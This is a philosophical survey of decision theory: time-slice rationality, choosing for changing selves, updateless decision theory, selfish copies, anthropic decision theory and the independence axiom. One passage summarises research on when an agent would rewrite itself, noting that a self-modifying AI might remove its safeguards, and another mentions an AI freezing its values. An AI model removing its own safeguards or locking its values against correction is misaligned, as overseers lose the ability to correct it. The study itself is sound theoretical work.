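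Seen this way, the collector on Monday and the collector on Tuesday resemble two people with different tastes who share a house. If each keeps paying to rearrange the furniture, they lose money as a pair, but nobody infers that one of them must be irrational. Schwarz makes a similar point in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, where he thinks an agent should treat its future acts like someone else's. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but this doesn't show that either chose badly.

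Strotz had already called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". He compared the consumer to a family of brothers in which the eldest living brother controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies. Each brother in control cares about all the brothers but weights their interests differently than his successor will, so he may want to restrict his successor's choices. Strotz concluded that respecting what "the consumer" wants has no clear meaning in such cases. In practice, he would trust a person to divide her resources between two dates that are both some years away, and would worry only about choices that bring immediate pleasure but leave her worse off later.

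A time-slice theorist can still criticise the naive collector, because her false belief about Tuesday was a fault on Monday. But the theorist cannot criticise someone who sees each change coming and plans around it. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon in January, a composer in February and a farmer in March, and sensibly prepares for each career while she wants it, without finishing her training for any of them. Hedden can call this unfortunate, like a failure of cooperation between strangers. His critics think the student herself has gone wrong, because one person has to live the whole life. The two sides agree about who loses the money in a money pump, so that argument cannot settle whether rationality applies to a person at a moment or over a lifetime.

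### Choosing for selves who will differ

Some changes of value seem reasonable even when people consider their lives as a whole. Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves* with his own long indecision about whether to adopt a child. He expects to value time with friends less if he becomes a parent. If the argument for constancy were sound, this expected change alone would count against the rationality of adopting.

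Pettigrew sees a foreseen change of preference as a problem about which values to use in deciding. In one of his examples, Fernando can sign a binding agreement that will send 10 per cent of his pension to charity once he retires. He currently wants to sign, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Under the standard theory, people should choose according to their beliefs and values, but the theory does not specify whether Fernando should use his present values or those he will have when the money is paid out.

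Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves. Suppose Fernando now values the donation at 10 and the gift to his children at 4, and in retirement will value them at 2 and 9. With equal weights, the donation scores 6 and the gift 6.5, so he should not sign. If his working self has a weight of 0.6 and his retired self 0.4, the donation scores 6.8 and the gift 6, so he should sign.

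These weights can also bring back the instability. If Fernando always gives 0.6 to his current self, then after he retires the donation scores 5.2 and the gift 7, and he regrets having signed. If he always gives 0.6 to his working self, the donation stays ahead. His ranking of the two options then stays constant even though his values change, because he chooses by the weighted average. Someone still has to choose the weights and explain how 10 on one self's scale can be compared with 9 on another's. Pettigrew discusses both problems at length. He also denies that an agent is irrational just because it can be exploited.

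This method leaves room for constancy but also lets Fernando's preferences shift, and he need not pretend that his later ones are mistaken. It requires him to care about what his other selves want, which Hedden would regard as optional.

### Why an agent might want to keep its values

Another argument for constancy starts from what the agent itself would choose. Suppose the collector could take a pill on Monday that would prevent Tuesday's change. She could then buy A for $1 and keep it, so by Monday's values the pill is worth up to $9. More generally, an agent that judges its possible future selves by its present utilities will tend to prefer one that shares those utilities, because that self will pursue what the agent now wants.

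The tendency has exceptions. A rival could pay the collector $20 to leave the pill alone. People may also want to change their own values. In an example from Pettigrew, Giang cares only about serious things and thinks joking with his friends is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He can learn to do so by spending time with a friend who balances seriousness and frivolity well.

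In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for the conditions under which an agent that follows UDT would leave itself unchanged. They are motivated by AI safety, since a system that can rewrite itself might remove its own safeguards, but they prove their results for idealised agents in general. They say that an agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify its other self.

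An agent using UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself, given only one assumption, called policy fairness: the expected utility of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For every policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without it. In the mugging, an agent might rewrite itself so that it pays after tails, or it might just pay. Both are worth 4,950, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. The assumption is essential, because if someone gave $1,000 to every agent that had altered its own code, UDT 1.1 would alter its code. Giang's wish does not fit the assumption either, because he cares about what he values as well as how he behaves.

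Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later choice it can't predict. UDT 1.0 does have to, and it can also get stuck with a worse outcome, as when it takes $10 in the coin game. An agent in that position would gladly change its answer for the other side of the coin, because taking $20 and forcing itself to do the same there would guarantee it $20.

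Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore excludes such failures of coordination and adds further conditions. A modification may change only one other response and may not trigger more modifications. It must have the same expected utility as behaving the same way outwardly while already being disposed to give the new response. The agent must know that it follows UDT 1.0, and it must expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it could pick now. The paper compares the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The conditions are demanding, and the paper only sketches its proofs.

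Even if future work relaxes their assumptions, results of this kind concern what an agent would choose for itself. Every comparison in the proofs uses the utility function the agent has when it decides. The proofs do not cover a change that happens to someone without their choosing it, as Fernando's does when he grows older. The modifications in the proofs alter the agent's responses, so a change of values that left every response the same would make no difference in the proofs.

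Demski and colleagues suggest that this kind of stability can serve as a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem. That may be a good objection to a decision theory, which then fails by its own standard. But the test cannot be used to choose between sets of values, since opposite ones can both pass it. The collector would choose on Monday to keep preferring A and on Tuesday, for the same reason, to keep preferring B.

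## Selfish values that depend on who and where you are

The picture collector reverses her preference because her taste changes overnight. A selfish person's preference can reverse without any change in taste when she learns which person she is, even if this information rules out no possible world.

### Two copies in two rooms

A machine scans a selfish woman in her sleep and replaces her with two exact copies, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Each copy wakes up knowing this, but not which room she is in. The copy in Room 1 can give up $10, and if she does, the copy in Room 2 receives $30. Each copy wants money for herself and doesn't care what the other gets.

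Before she looks at the number on her door, each copy thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. She therefore values the rule "Room 1 pays" at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 30 = +10, and both copies would agree to it. After they look, the copy in Room 1 values paying at −10, while the copy in Room 2 values that payment at +30.

In the counterfactual mugging, one could attribute a similar reversal to a change in the agent's probabilities, since learning that the coin landed tails ruled out every heads world. But learning the door number rules out no world, because both copies already knew there was one of them in each room. Each has learned only where she is in the world, which philosophers call *self-locating* information. Yet the copy in Room 1 has changed her ranking of two complete outcomes. She used to prefer that Room 1 lose $10 and Room 2 gain $30, and now she prefers that nobody pay.

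She could protest that she has wanted more money for herself all along. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such agents to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Their preferences are identical when stated in terms of "my country" but differ when each country is named. Similarly, the wording of the copies' preferences stays constant, but the outcomes they favour change.

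The woman's utility function is constant again if it scores pairs of a possible world and a person in it. If the person in Room 1 pays, the pair with that person always scores −10, and the pair with the person in Room 2 always scores 30. When she reads the door number, she rules out one pair, so only her probabilities change. But she still abandons the rule she favoured a minute earlier, and two copies with the same utility function still want opposite outcomes.

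### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai approached selfishness as an engineering problem. In *Where do selfish values come from?* he asked how one could build a selfish agent, hoping that the answer would help to explain selfishness in people. He found three designs:

- The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximises the reward it receives through its senses, works this way.
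- The agent has a fixed utility function over whole worlds, as in UDT, and that function contains a detailed description of the agent from the moment of its creation.
- The agent has a utility function over whole worlds that changes as it observes things. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

According to Dai, agents of the first and third designs refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. They are not *reflectively consistent*, meaning that they would change how they make decisions if they could.

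A commenter doubted that the mugging has a right answer and asked whether there was any other objection to the first design. The two rooms are modelled on the reply, a simpler case that needs no Omega or counterfactual world. An egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist expects to become either copy with equal probability, it values the generous choice at 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the selfish one at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But the copy that chooses will take the 1 unit for itself, so the egoist would want to become some other kind of agent before the copying.

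The third design directly produces the reversal in the two rooms. The woman begins by giving both copies a weight of 1, so paying is worth −10 + 30 = 20. Once one copy reads "Room 1", she gives no weight to the copy who read "Room 2", so paying is worth −10.

An agent of the second design has no such trouble because its values never change. Dai objects that this design does not fit people, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter replied that a brain needs only a pointer. A number that marks a position in a computer's files picks out the right data as long as it stays on that computer, and a brain could favour the person it belongs to in the same way, without a description. This would explain how an infant can be selfish. A pointer doesn't help the two copies, though, because both carry the same one and it picks out a different woman in each room.

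Dai thought it plausible that people are selfish because they are agents of the first or third design, or because they once were and have since turned themselves into agents of the second. He then asked what someone with selfish values should do about them on reflection. An AI of the third design would freeze its values, because that would best serve its current values. But a person might decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and restore the ones she had before.

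These remedies lead to opposite choices in the two-room case. If the copy in Room 1 freezes her values after reading her door number, she will care only about the person in Room 1 and refuse to pay. If she rewinds them to the moment before she read it, she will care about both copies and pay. Freezing them at that earlier moment would have the same effect as rewinding. Dai noted that someone who rewinds to before her first observation is no longer selfish, because an agent of the third design starts out caring about everyone. He also considered keeping both selfish values and the "irrational" way of deciding, because people may value having a decision theory that isn't too alien to them. He did not choose among these options.

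### What UDT's utility function leaves out

In September 2023 Dai listed the problems he thought UDT had left open, and put indexical values first. He wrote that UDT appears to solve the problem of selfish reversals only because the form of its utility function assumes the agent has no indexical values.

This function scores execution histories, which record what happens to everyone in a world but don't mark anyone as "me". The score can therefore depend on whether the person in Room 1 gets $30, but not on whether "I" get $30 until someone replaces "I" with a description.

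This does not force UDT to be impartial. Dai explained in a comment the same month that a UDT agent can value some of its copies more than others, provided that the weights stay fixed for all time and do not respond to what the agent observes. Let the first weight apply to money received in Room 1 and the second to money received in Room 2. The value of "Room 1 pays" is then:

| Values | Before reading the door number | After reading "Room 1" | After reading "Room 2" |
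|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (1, 1) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed weights (1, 0) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Selfish | 10 | −10 | 30 |

The agent is consistent under either set of fixed weights, but it acts in opposite ways under the two. With weights (1, k), it favours paying whenever 30k is greater than 10, which only requires the other copy to count for more than a third as much as the agent itself.

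The weights (1, 0) do not express selfishness in UDT's terms. If both copies have them, the copy in Room 2 cares only about the copy in Room 1, so she wants that copy to keep the $10 even though she loses $30 herself. No fixed pair of weights makes each copy favour herself, because the weights would have to be (1, 0) in Room 1 and (0, 1) in Room 2.

An updateless agent could instead keep the selfish score and refuse to update on its location. The woman would still value "Room 1 pays" at +10 after reading her door number, and would pay from Room 1 knowing that she herself would lose. But an agent with fixed weights of (½, ½) on the two copies scores every rule exactly as she does. Her even chances of being either copy therefore amount to equal concern for both, much as the caring measure treats a prior over worlds as concern for those worlds.

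Dai made his point about weights in reply to a commenter who thought the dispute between CDT and UDT was largely about values. The commenter argued that when one copy makes itself worse off to benefit others, UDT's advice suits someone who values all her copies equally, while CDT's suits someone who cares only about the copy she turns out to be. Which theory is rational would then be a mostly verbal question. Dai agreed that this explains much of the resistance to UDT but denied that only a verbal question remains, because people who could modify themselves would have an incentive to give up both CDT and their indexical values. Values also can't explain the whole difference, since the theories disagree about the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs even when each program is selfish.

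### Anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, tried to bring selfish agents within an updateless theory. His *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) aims to find the correct decision in Sleeping Beauty and similar problems without first settling what probability the agent should assign to heads. He later described the theory as a version of UDT for problems about self-location.

In one of his cases, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one person after heads and two identical people after tails, in separate rooms. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Because they are identical, either all of them buy at a given price or none do. The most they should pay depends on what they care about:

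| What each person cares about | Value of buying at price x | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain of everyone created | ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average gain of everyone created | ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) | £1/2 |
| Her own gain, "physically" selfish | ¼(−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Her own gain, "psychologically" selfish | ¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) | £1/2 |

Armstrong names the possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White to separate the two kinds of selfishness. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and it is equally likely to be either. A physically selfish Beauty gives a score of zero to the world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts Snow White's loss in that world as her own, because Snow White has exactly the same mind and there is no other copy. In ordinary life, nobody needs to choose between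 these definitions.

The prices of £2/3 and £1/2 are what someone would pay if she gave tails a probability of 2/3 or 1/2. Philosophers are divided between these two answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Armstrong suggests that their intuitions differ partly because the usual problem doesn't specify what Beauty values.

Armstrong's treatment of selfish agents needs an extra assumption. His main principle is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, but this doesn't cover selfish copies, because their preferences differ. He therefore assumes that two situations with the same set-up, the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs call for the same choice. Under this assumption, a psychologically selfish person buys at the same prices as someone who cares about the average. Armstrong acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could reject the assumption, but suggests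 thinking of it as a deal that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow.

Dai asked what happens when such an agent learns which room she is in. Suppose someone tells her that she is in Room 1, which is occupied whether the coin lands heads or tails, and offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong (2011) answered in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* that this news changes her utility as well as her information. Before she hears it, her utility in the tails world is the average for the two rooms, and afterwards it is the utility of Room 1 alone.

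If the ticket costs 60 cents, a commitment to buy it if she is in Room 1 is worth 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × ½ × (−0.60) = +0.05 before she knows her room. The second term is halved because, after tails, she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing. Once she knows she is in Room 1, buying is worth 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × (−0.60) = −0.10. The most she will pay falls from about 67 cents to 50 cents. Armstrong concluded that selfish agents must either keep such commitments or risk exploitation.

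This reversal depends on her keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 after she learns which room she is in. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads and Room 1, 1/4 for tails and Room 1, and 1/4 for tails and Room 2. If she treats learning that she is in Room 1 as evidence, the probability of heads rises to 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3, and she will pay up to 67 cents, as she planned. Updating in this way can't help the two women who must decide whether the person in Room 1 pays, because they are uncertain only about which of them is which.

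Dai also challenged Armstrong with a case that involves no copies. Someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people how it landed and tells one person the opposite. You hear "heads". A ticket paying $1 on heads seems obviously worth up to 99 cents to you. But if you buy it for x dollars and average only over people who might be you, those who heard "heads", you gain 1 − x in the heads world and lose x in the tails world. With even odds on the coin, you should then pay no more than 50 cents. Armstrong replied that averaging over all 100 people gives 99 cents, and that a narrower average would have to account for how much more likely people are to hear "heads" when it is true. Dai was fairly confident that Armstrong's method was the wrong account of selfish preferences.

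### Defective values or an incomplete theory

One response to these troubles treats indexical values as a defect, because people who had them would get rid of them. Before looking at its door, each copy would gain an expected $10 from caring permanently about both copies. Armstrong calls selfishness "not a stable concept" because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. A reply to Dai's 2023 list compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person's preferences at different times conflict. The reply called it irrational not to commit in advance to caring about one's copies.

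This argument is good advice for someone who has not yet looked at her door. The copy who already knows she is in Room 1 has no selfish reason to follow it. If she could alter her values now, she would fix them at (1, 0), so that later news could not make her care about someone else. Her values would no longer shift with her situation, but she would still favor one person over another. Showing that she should care about the copy in Room 2 also requires explaining why the values she had before she looked should override her current ones.

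The other response is that people have legitimate indexical values, which UDT leaves out. Suppose a patient wakes without her memory and learns that Smith, who is either she or the patient in the next bed, faces a painful operation tomorrow. A nurse then tells her that she is Smith. She has learned nothing new about what will happen to Smith, but it seems reasonable for her to dread the operation more than before. A fixed weight on Smith's pain cannot represent this change. Anyone who accepts such values must also accept that two people with identical preferences can make an agreement, learn only who they are, and then disagree about whether to carry it out.

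Dai returned to the question in March 2024, in an exchange with Anthony DiGiovanni about the latter's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which defends agents who treat their own existence and location as evidence. Dai pointed out that agents able to modify themselves will often have reason to remove their indexical values, so most agents may eventually descend from ones that did. He found it strange that so few agents would have indexical values if those values are correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents lack indexical values because their predecessors bound them, whereas nobody has bound him. He wrote that "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds" when the real world has its own problems.

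Dai then asked DiGiovanni to imagine resolving to judge his future choices by his present prior. When the time came to act on it, DiGiovanni could reflect that if he had known about updatelessness at 15, he would have made the same resolution about the prior he held then. Only a historical accident had prevented it, and Dai saw nothing to stop him from acting as if he had made it. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct, since the earlier self who would have objected is hypothetical and its perspective isn't his. Dai allowed that the question could be resolved either way, and said his position was essentially the one he had reached when he first asked whether to freeze selfish values, rewind them or keep them.

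## Whether a constant preference must maximise expected utility

UDT has an updateless agent rank policies by expected utility, whatever weights the agent gives to people and worlds. But the agent could also keep the same ranking before and after every observation by using a different rule, such as always preferring the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. Vladimir Nesov has argued that updatelessness removes the usual reason for choosing expected utility over such a rule.

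The usual reason for requiring an agent to maximise expected utility is that its many decisions should fit together. Suppose a woman who hates getting soaked carries her umbrella when the chance of rain is 40 per cent but leaves it at home when the chance is 60 per cent, though nothing else differs. Either choice could be sensible on its own, but no fixed utilities fit both. For an agent that updates, requiring all such choices to fit together gives its preferences the form of expected utility. A UDT agent chooses a policy once, and everything it later does is part of that choice, so Nesov argues that it has no second decision to make coherent with the first.

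One could still ask what the agent would have chosen if some policies had been unavailable, and check whether those choices cohere. Nesov replies that this means imagining an agent that learns which options remain and updates on that information, which a UDT agent doesn't do. He also sees a difficulty for updatelessness here, because he finds it natural that an agent's separate actions should cohere.

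### The independence axiom

A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can take the form of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), its preferences don't run in circles (transitivity), and small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference (continuity). The fourth axiom, *independence*, requires that for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero,

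A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same third option C into two options with the same probability must not change which is better. The axiom is based on *separability*, the idea that what would happen in one branch should not affect how the agent ranks its options in another. After an observation, separability amounts to consequentialism, meaning that the agent should choose without regard to branches that can no longer happen.

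The Allais paradox, known since 1953, shows that people often violate independence:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | €1 million for certain | 89% chance of €1 million, 10% of €5 million, 1% of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of €1 million, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of €5 million, 90% of nothing |

Most people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Let u(x) be the utility of x million euros. The first preference requires 0.11 × u(1) to exceed 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires the opposite. In each choice, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same payoff. The two choices differ only in that payoff, which is a million euros in the first and nothing in the second.

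Playing the game in two stages connects this to dynamic consistency. With probability 0.89 the game ends at once and pays the shared amount. Otherwise the player chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. Someone with the common preferences plans to take the certain million if the shared amount is a million, and to gamble if it is nothing. At the second stage, though, she faces the same options in both games. If she ignores the branch that did not happen, she must choose the same way in both, which breaks one of her plans. In 1988 Peter Hammond proved that, in general, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence.

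### Risks already borne

Hammond's result does not apply to an agent that rejects consequentialism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence has no reason to accept consequentialism. Such an agent has borne a risk even if it did not materialise, and having borne it can affect what the agent prefers next, just as someone who ate a large lunch may reasonably want a smaller dinner. In the same way, a player who has just missed an 89 per cent chance of a million can follow their plan by taking the certain million, and one who has just escaped an 89 per cent chance of nothing can follow theirs by gambling.

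A UDT agent also lets branches that did not happen affect its choice, but for a different reason. In the Allais game, the player can't change what the 89 per cent branch would have paid. That branch matters to her only because her ranking of lotteries is not separable. A UDT agent would ignore it, since it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans. In the counterfactual mugging, what the agent does after tails determines what it receives after heads, so the heads branch matters even though the agent's ranking is separable. An agent that treated the missed $10,000 as a fixed part of its past would refuse to pay, because it would lose $100 and gain nothing.

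*On The Independence Axiom* (LessWrong, March 2026) overlooks this difference when it presents UDT as further evidence against independence. It argues soundly from Hammond's result that an agent can violate independence without being exploited if it sticks to its plans. But UDT as Dai wrote it gives up only a premise in the argument for independence, and its choice of policies still satisfies the axiom. It treats paying Omega and refusing as two lotteries and ranks them by expected utility. A commenter made this objection, and the post's author agreed that the apparent violations might arise only from looking at single acts.

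The post's main example is a gambler who maximises the long-run growth of her wealth. A bet that adds 50 per cent or takes away 40 per cent with equal chances raises average wealth by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she will probably go broke if she stakes everything each time, and she does better to bet a fraction. Another commenter replied that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth would also bet a fraction, and satisfies independence. The author answered that the two would differ where gains add up instead of compounding, but the commenter was not persuaded.

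### When the outcome includes somebody else

Dai had doubted the axiom two months before he proposed UDT. He thought it made sense when p was the probability of a possible world, because if only one world is actual, what happens in the others should not affect what one prefers in it. But in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009), he asked what happens when p is the probability of being a particular person within a world.

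His example is a game with two vaccines. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a working vaccine. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and it is equally likely to be either. You will both press the same button, so pressing A or B succeeds half the time, but pressing C always succeeds.

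If the outcomes are "I get A" and "I get B", pressing C looks like an even mixture of the two. You are indifferent between pressing A and pressing B, so independence implies that you should also be indifferent between either one and the mixture, yet C is clearly better. The conflict disappears if the outcomes describe both people: "both get A", "both get B" and "one gets each". The probability of being the original then doesn't affect the decision. UDT avoids the conflict in this way because it assigns utilities to complete histories. Nesov replied to Dai that the problem extends beyond uncertainty about location, because agents in different possible worlds can also act for one another's benefit.

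In a comment on the 2026 post, Elliott Thornley also enlarged the outcomes to defend independence against the Allais paradox. He argued that getting nothing after turning down a certain million brings extra disappointment, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing when that was likely anyway. The post's author replied that this defence can excuse any pattern of choices, so the axiom would forbid nothing. Another commenter suggested a test in which the money goes to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. Someone who still made the usual Allais choices could not be making them to avoid her own disappointment.

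### The couple who do not switch cities

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, rejects the axiom. In the discussion under *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he calls utility theory "a theoretical mistake" that seems obviously correct to people who haven't thought about updatelessness.

He gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. There is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant ranks lotteries by the geometric average of the two people's expected utilities. With equal weights, this gives the same ranking as multiplying them, as in Nash bargaining. Suppose their utilities are 6 and 2 for Atlanta, 4 and 5 for Boston, and 4 and 10 for California, with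 Alice's first each time:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta for certain | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Boston for certain | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 36.96 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 36 |

If California had never been possible, the couple would choose Boston and would pay a penny to switch to it from Atlanta. With California possible, they make Atlanta their fallback, because Bob already expects to do so well that it seems fair to favour Alice in the remaining cases. This violates independence, since adding the same 80 per cent chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference between them.

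The job falls through, and a trader offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple who updated would compare 12 for Atlanta with 20 for Boston and accept. The trader could have exploited them from the start. Suppose their plan initially had Boston as the fallback. Before the news, they would pay a penny to change the fallback to Atlanta, and afterwards a second penny to change it back. If Bob got the job instead, they would have spent the first penny for nothing.

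Garrabrant's couple are updateless, so they still compare 36.96 with 36 and decline the swap. A longer series of offers would not help the trader, because the couple's policy covers their response to every offer. If accepting some offers would leave them in the same city in every case but with less money, refusing them all would be a better policy, and they would follow it.

The standard argument for independence depends on the agent accepting the swap. In Schwarz's version, an agent that cares only about money and violates the axioms will be disposed to incur an avoidable financial loss. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, describes the general strategy as showing that an agent that violates the axiom would sometimes have to act against its own preference. He argues that versions of the axiom differ in the assumptions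 they need for this defence. Thornley also cited an objection of Gustafsson's to resolute choice, which is that someone who sticks to a plan either acts against her current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed her preferences, which does nothing to defend the original ones.

Whether the objection applies to the couple depends on what they prefer after the news. If their preference is whatever they would choose if this were their only decision, they prefer Boston and are acting against that preference. If their preference is their ranking of whole plans, they have neither changed it nor acted against it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports the second view for people whose attitudes to risky prospects are part of what they ultimately want. If fairness across branches matters to the couple for its own sake, the paper's argument implies that their behaviour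 in such cases can't prove that they are irrational.

One commenter on Garrabrant's post argued that both spouses would do better if Bob kept Boston and compensated Alice. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen a decision so big that it wasn't obvious Bob could compensate her. Another objection is that a rule for settling a couple's disagreements is not a preference, but Garrabrant thinks one person can sensibly use such a rule for her own competing desires.

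### What Pareto optimality guarantees

According to the post *there are no coherence theorems*, none of the theorems usually cited under that name proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available to it. Complete-class theorems, which come from statistics, support a more limited conclusion. A simple version has three conditions:

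- There are finitely many possible worlds and finitely many policies.
- The agent can choose at random between policies, with any probabilities it likes.
- Each world has its own utility scale for what happens there, and a randomised policy is worth its average utility in that world.

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other, including randomised ones, does better in some world without doing worse in another. Under these conditions, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

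w₁ × u₁(policy) + w₂ × u₂(policy) + …

for some positive weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1, where u₁ is its utility in the first world and so on. These weights can play the part of a prior.

The condition about randomising is essential. Suppose there are two worlds and three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two policies beats the third in both worlds, yet no weights make the third best, because one of the first two always has a weighted average of at least 5, while the third has 4. But an agent that tosses a coin between the first two gets an average of 5 in each world, so the third is not Pareto-optimal once randomising is allowed. If the values of all policies, including randomised ones, are plotted on a graph with one axis for each world, they fill a shape with no dents. A straight line can touch this shape at any Pareto-optimal point without cutting through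 it, and the slope of the line gives the weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so they need not match the odds of a fair coin. In the mugging, paying does better after heads and refusing does better after tails, so both policies are Pareto-optimal. Paying is best if the weight on tails is below about 0.99; above that, refusing is.

A constant preference also doesn't require an agent to use the same weights in different problems. The same mathematics applies if Alice and Bob take the place of the two worlds. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities if Alice's weight is between 0.6 and 0.8. Choosing Boston when California was never possible requires her weight to be below 0.6, so no single set of weights fits both choices. The couple violates independence only across two different problems, and Nesov argues that an updateless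 agent faces only one problem.

### Utilities without probabilities

The theorem's third condition assumes a kind of separability, because it requires the agent to evaluate what happens in each world without regard to the others. Dai's original proposal didn't assume this, since its utility function assigned a value to a whole list of histories.

A variant of UDT discussed on LessWrong drops probabilities and gives the agent only a utility for each *combined outcome*, which specifies what happens in every possible world. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent compares "+10,000 after heads and −100 after tails" with "0 after both". An agent that scores a combined outcome by the average of the two amounts would pay, while one that scores it by the smaller amount would refuse. Neither agent updates on seeing tails, so each ranks the policies the same way before and after.

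If every policy leads to one known combined outcome, the scores only rank the policies. Doubling or cubing every score wouldn't change the agent's choice, and the independence axiom has no lotteries to restrict. Lotteries return if the agent randomises, or if it can't work out which combined outcome a policy leads to. For the second case, Dai had used expected utility only as a placeholder, and in the 2026 discussion he wrote that as far as he knew the problem was still open.

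Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that even an agent choosing once among complete plans should satisfy independence. On Fallenstein's principle, if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, the plan should already seem more attractive. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that real agents live through time and cannot survey all histories from outside. That objection is little help to a UDT agent, which deliberately chooses as if it could. The couple can better reply that, for them, a plan's value is not built up from its value in each branch separately. Fallenstein's principle assumes this separability, so it will not persuade anyone who rejects it.

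Constancy and expected utility maximisation are therefore separate requirements. In the mugging, an agent that updates maximises expected utility at every moment but reverses its ranking of policies. The agent that always judges policies by their worst case keeps a constant ranking but doesn't maximise expected utility. UDT requires both, and an argument for keeping a ranking of policies fixed doesn't establish how the agent should rank them.

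## Reasons for and against following a policy you never adopted

An agent that has always followed UDT pays Omega because it has always ranked paying above refusing. Someone who has never heard of UDT might learn of the game only when Omega tells her that the coin landed tails. She can see that paying was the better policy before the toss, but it will now cost her $100 and bring her nothing, so she needs a reason to act on a ranking she never held.

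*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 LessWrong post, looks for reasons to follow UDT that could persuade someone who starts with other views about decisions. The reasons it considers are an earlier commitment, concern for other possible worlds, the chance of being a simulation, and the failings of rival theories. It sets selfishness aside by assuming that the person's values are not indexical.

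### Committing before the game begins

The newcomer might have prepared for games like this without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose that last year she followed CDT or EDT and noticed that she would sometimes abandon plans she favoured at the time. She could have resolved to handle every later problem the way she would have committed to handling it that day, had she known about it. An agent that binds itself this way becomes a *Son of X*, where X is the theory it followed until then.

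The commitment's scope depends on X. Suppose Omega scans the agent on Monday to predict whether she would pay, she commits on Tuesday, and Omega tosses the coin on Wednesday. Let p be her probability on Tuesday that the scan showed she would pay.

CDT treats p as fixed because the scan is already over. Committing to pay is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000p = 5,000p − 50, while committing to refuse is worth 5,000p. Refusing is better by 50 whatever p is, so the Son of CDT refuses. Under EDT, her commitment is evidence about the scan. If Omega is reliable, p is close to 1 if she commits to paying and close to 0 if she commits to refusing. Paying is worth about 4,950 and refusing about 0, so the Son of EDT pays.

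| Order of events | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment, scan, request after tails | Pays | Pays |
| Scan, commitment, request after tails | Refuses | Pays |
| Scan, request after tails, commitment | Refuses | Refuses |

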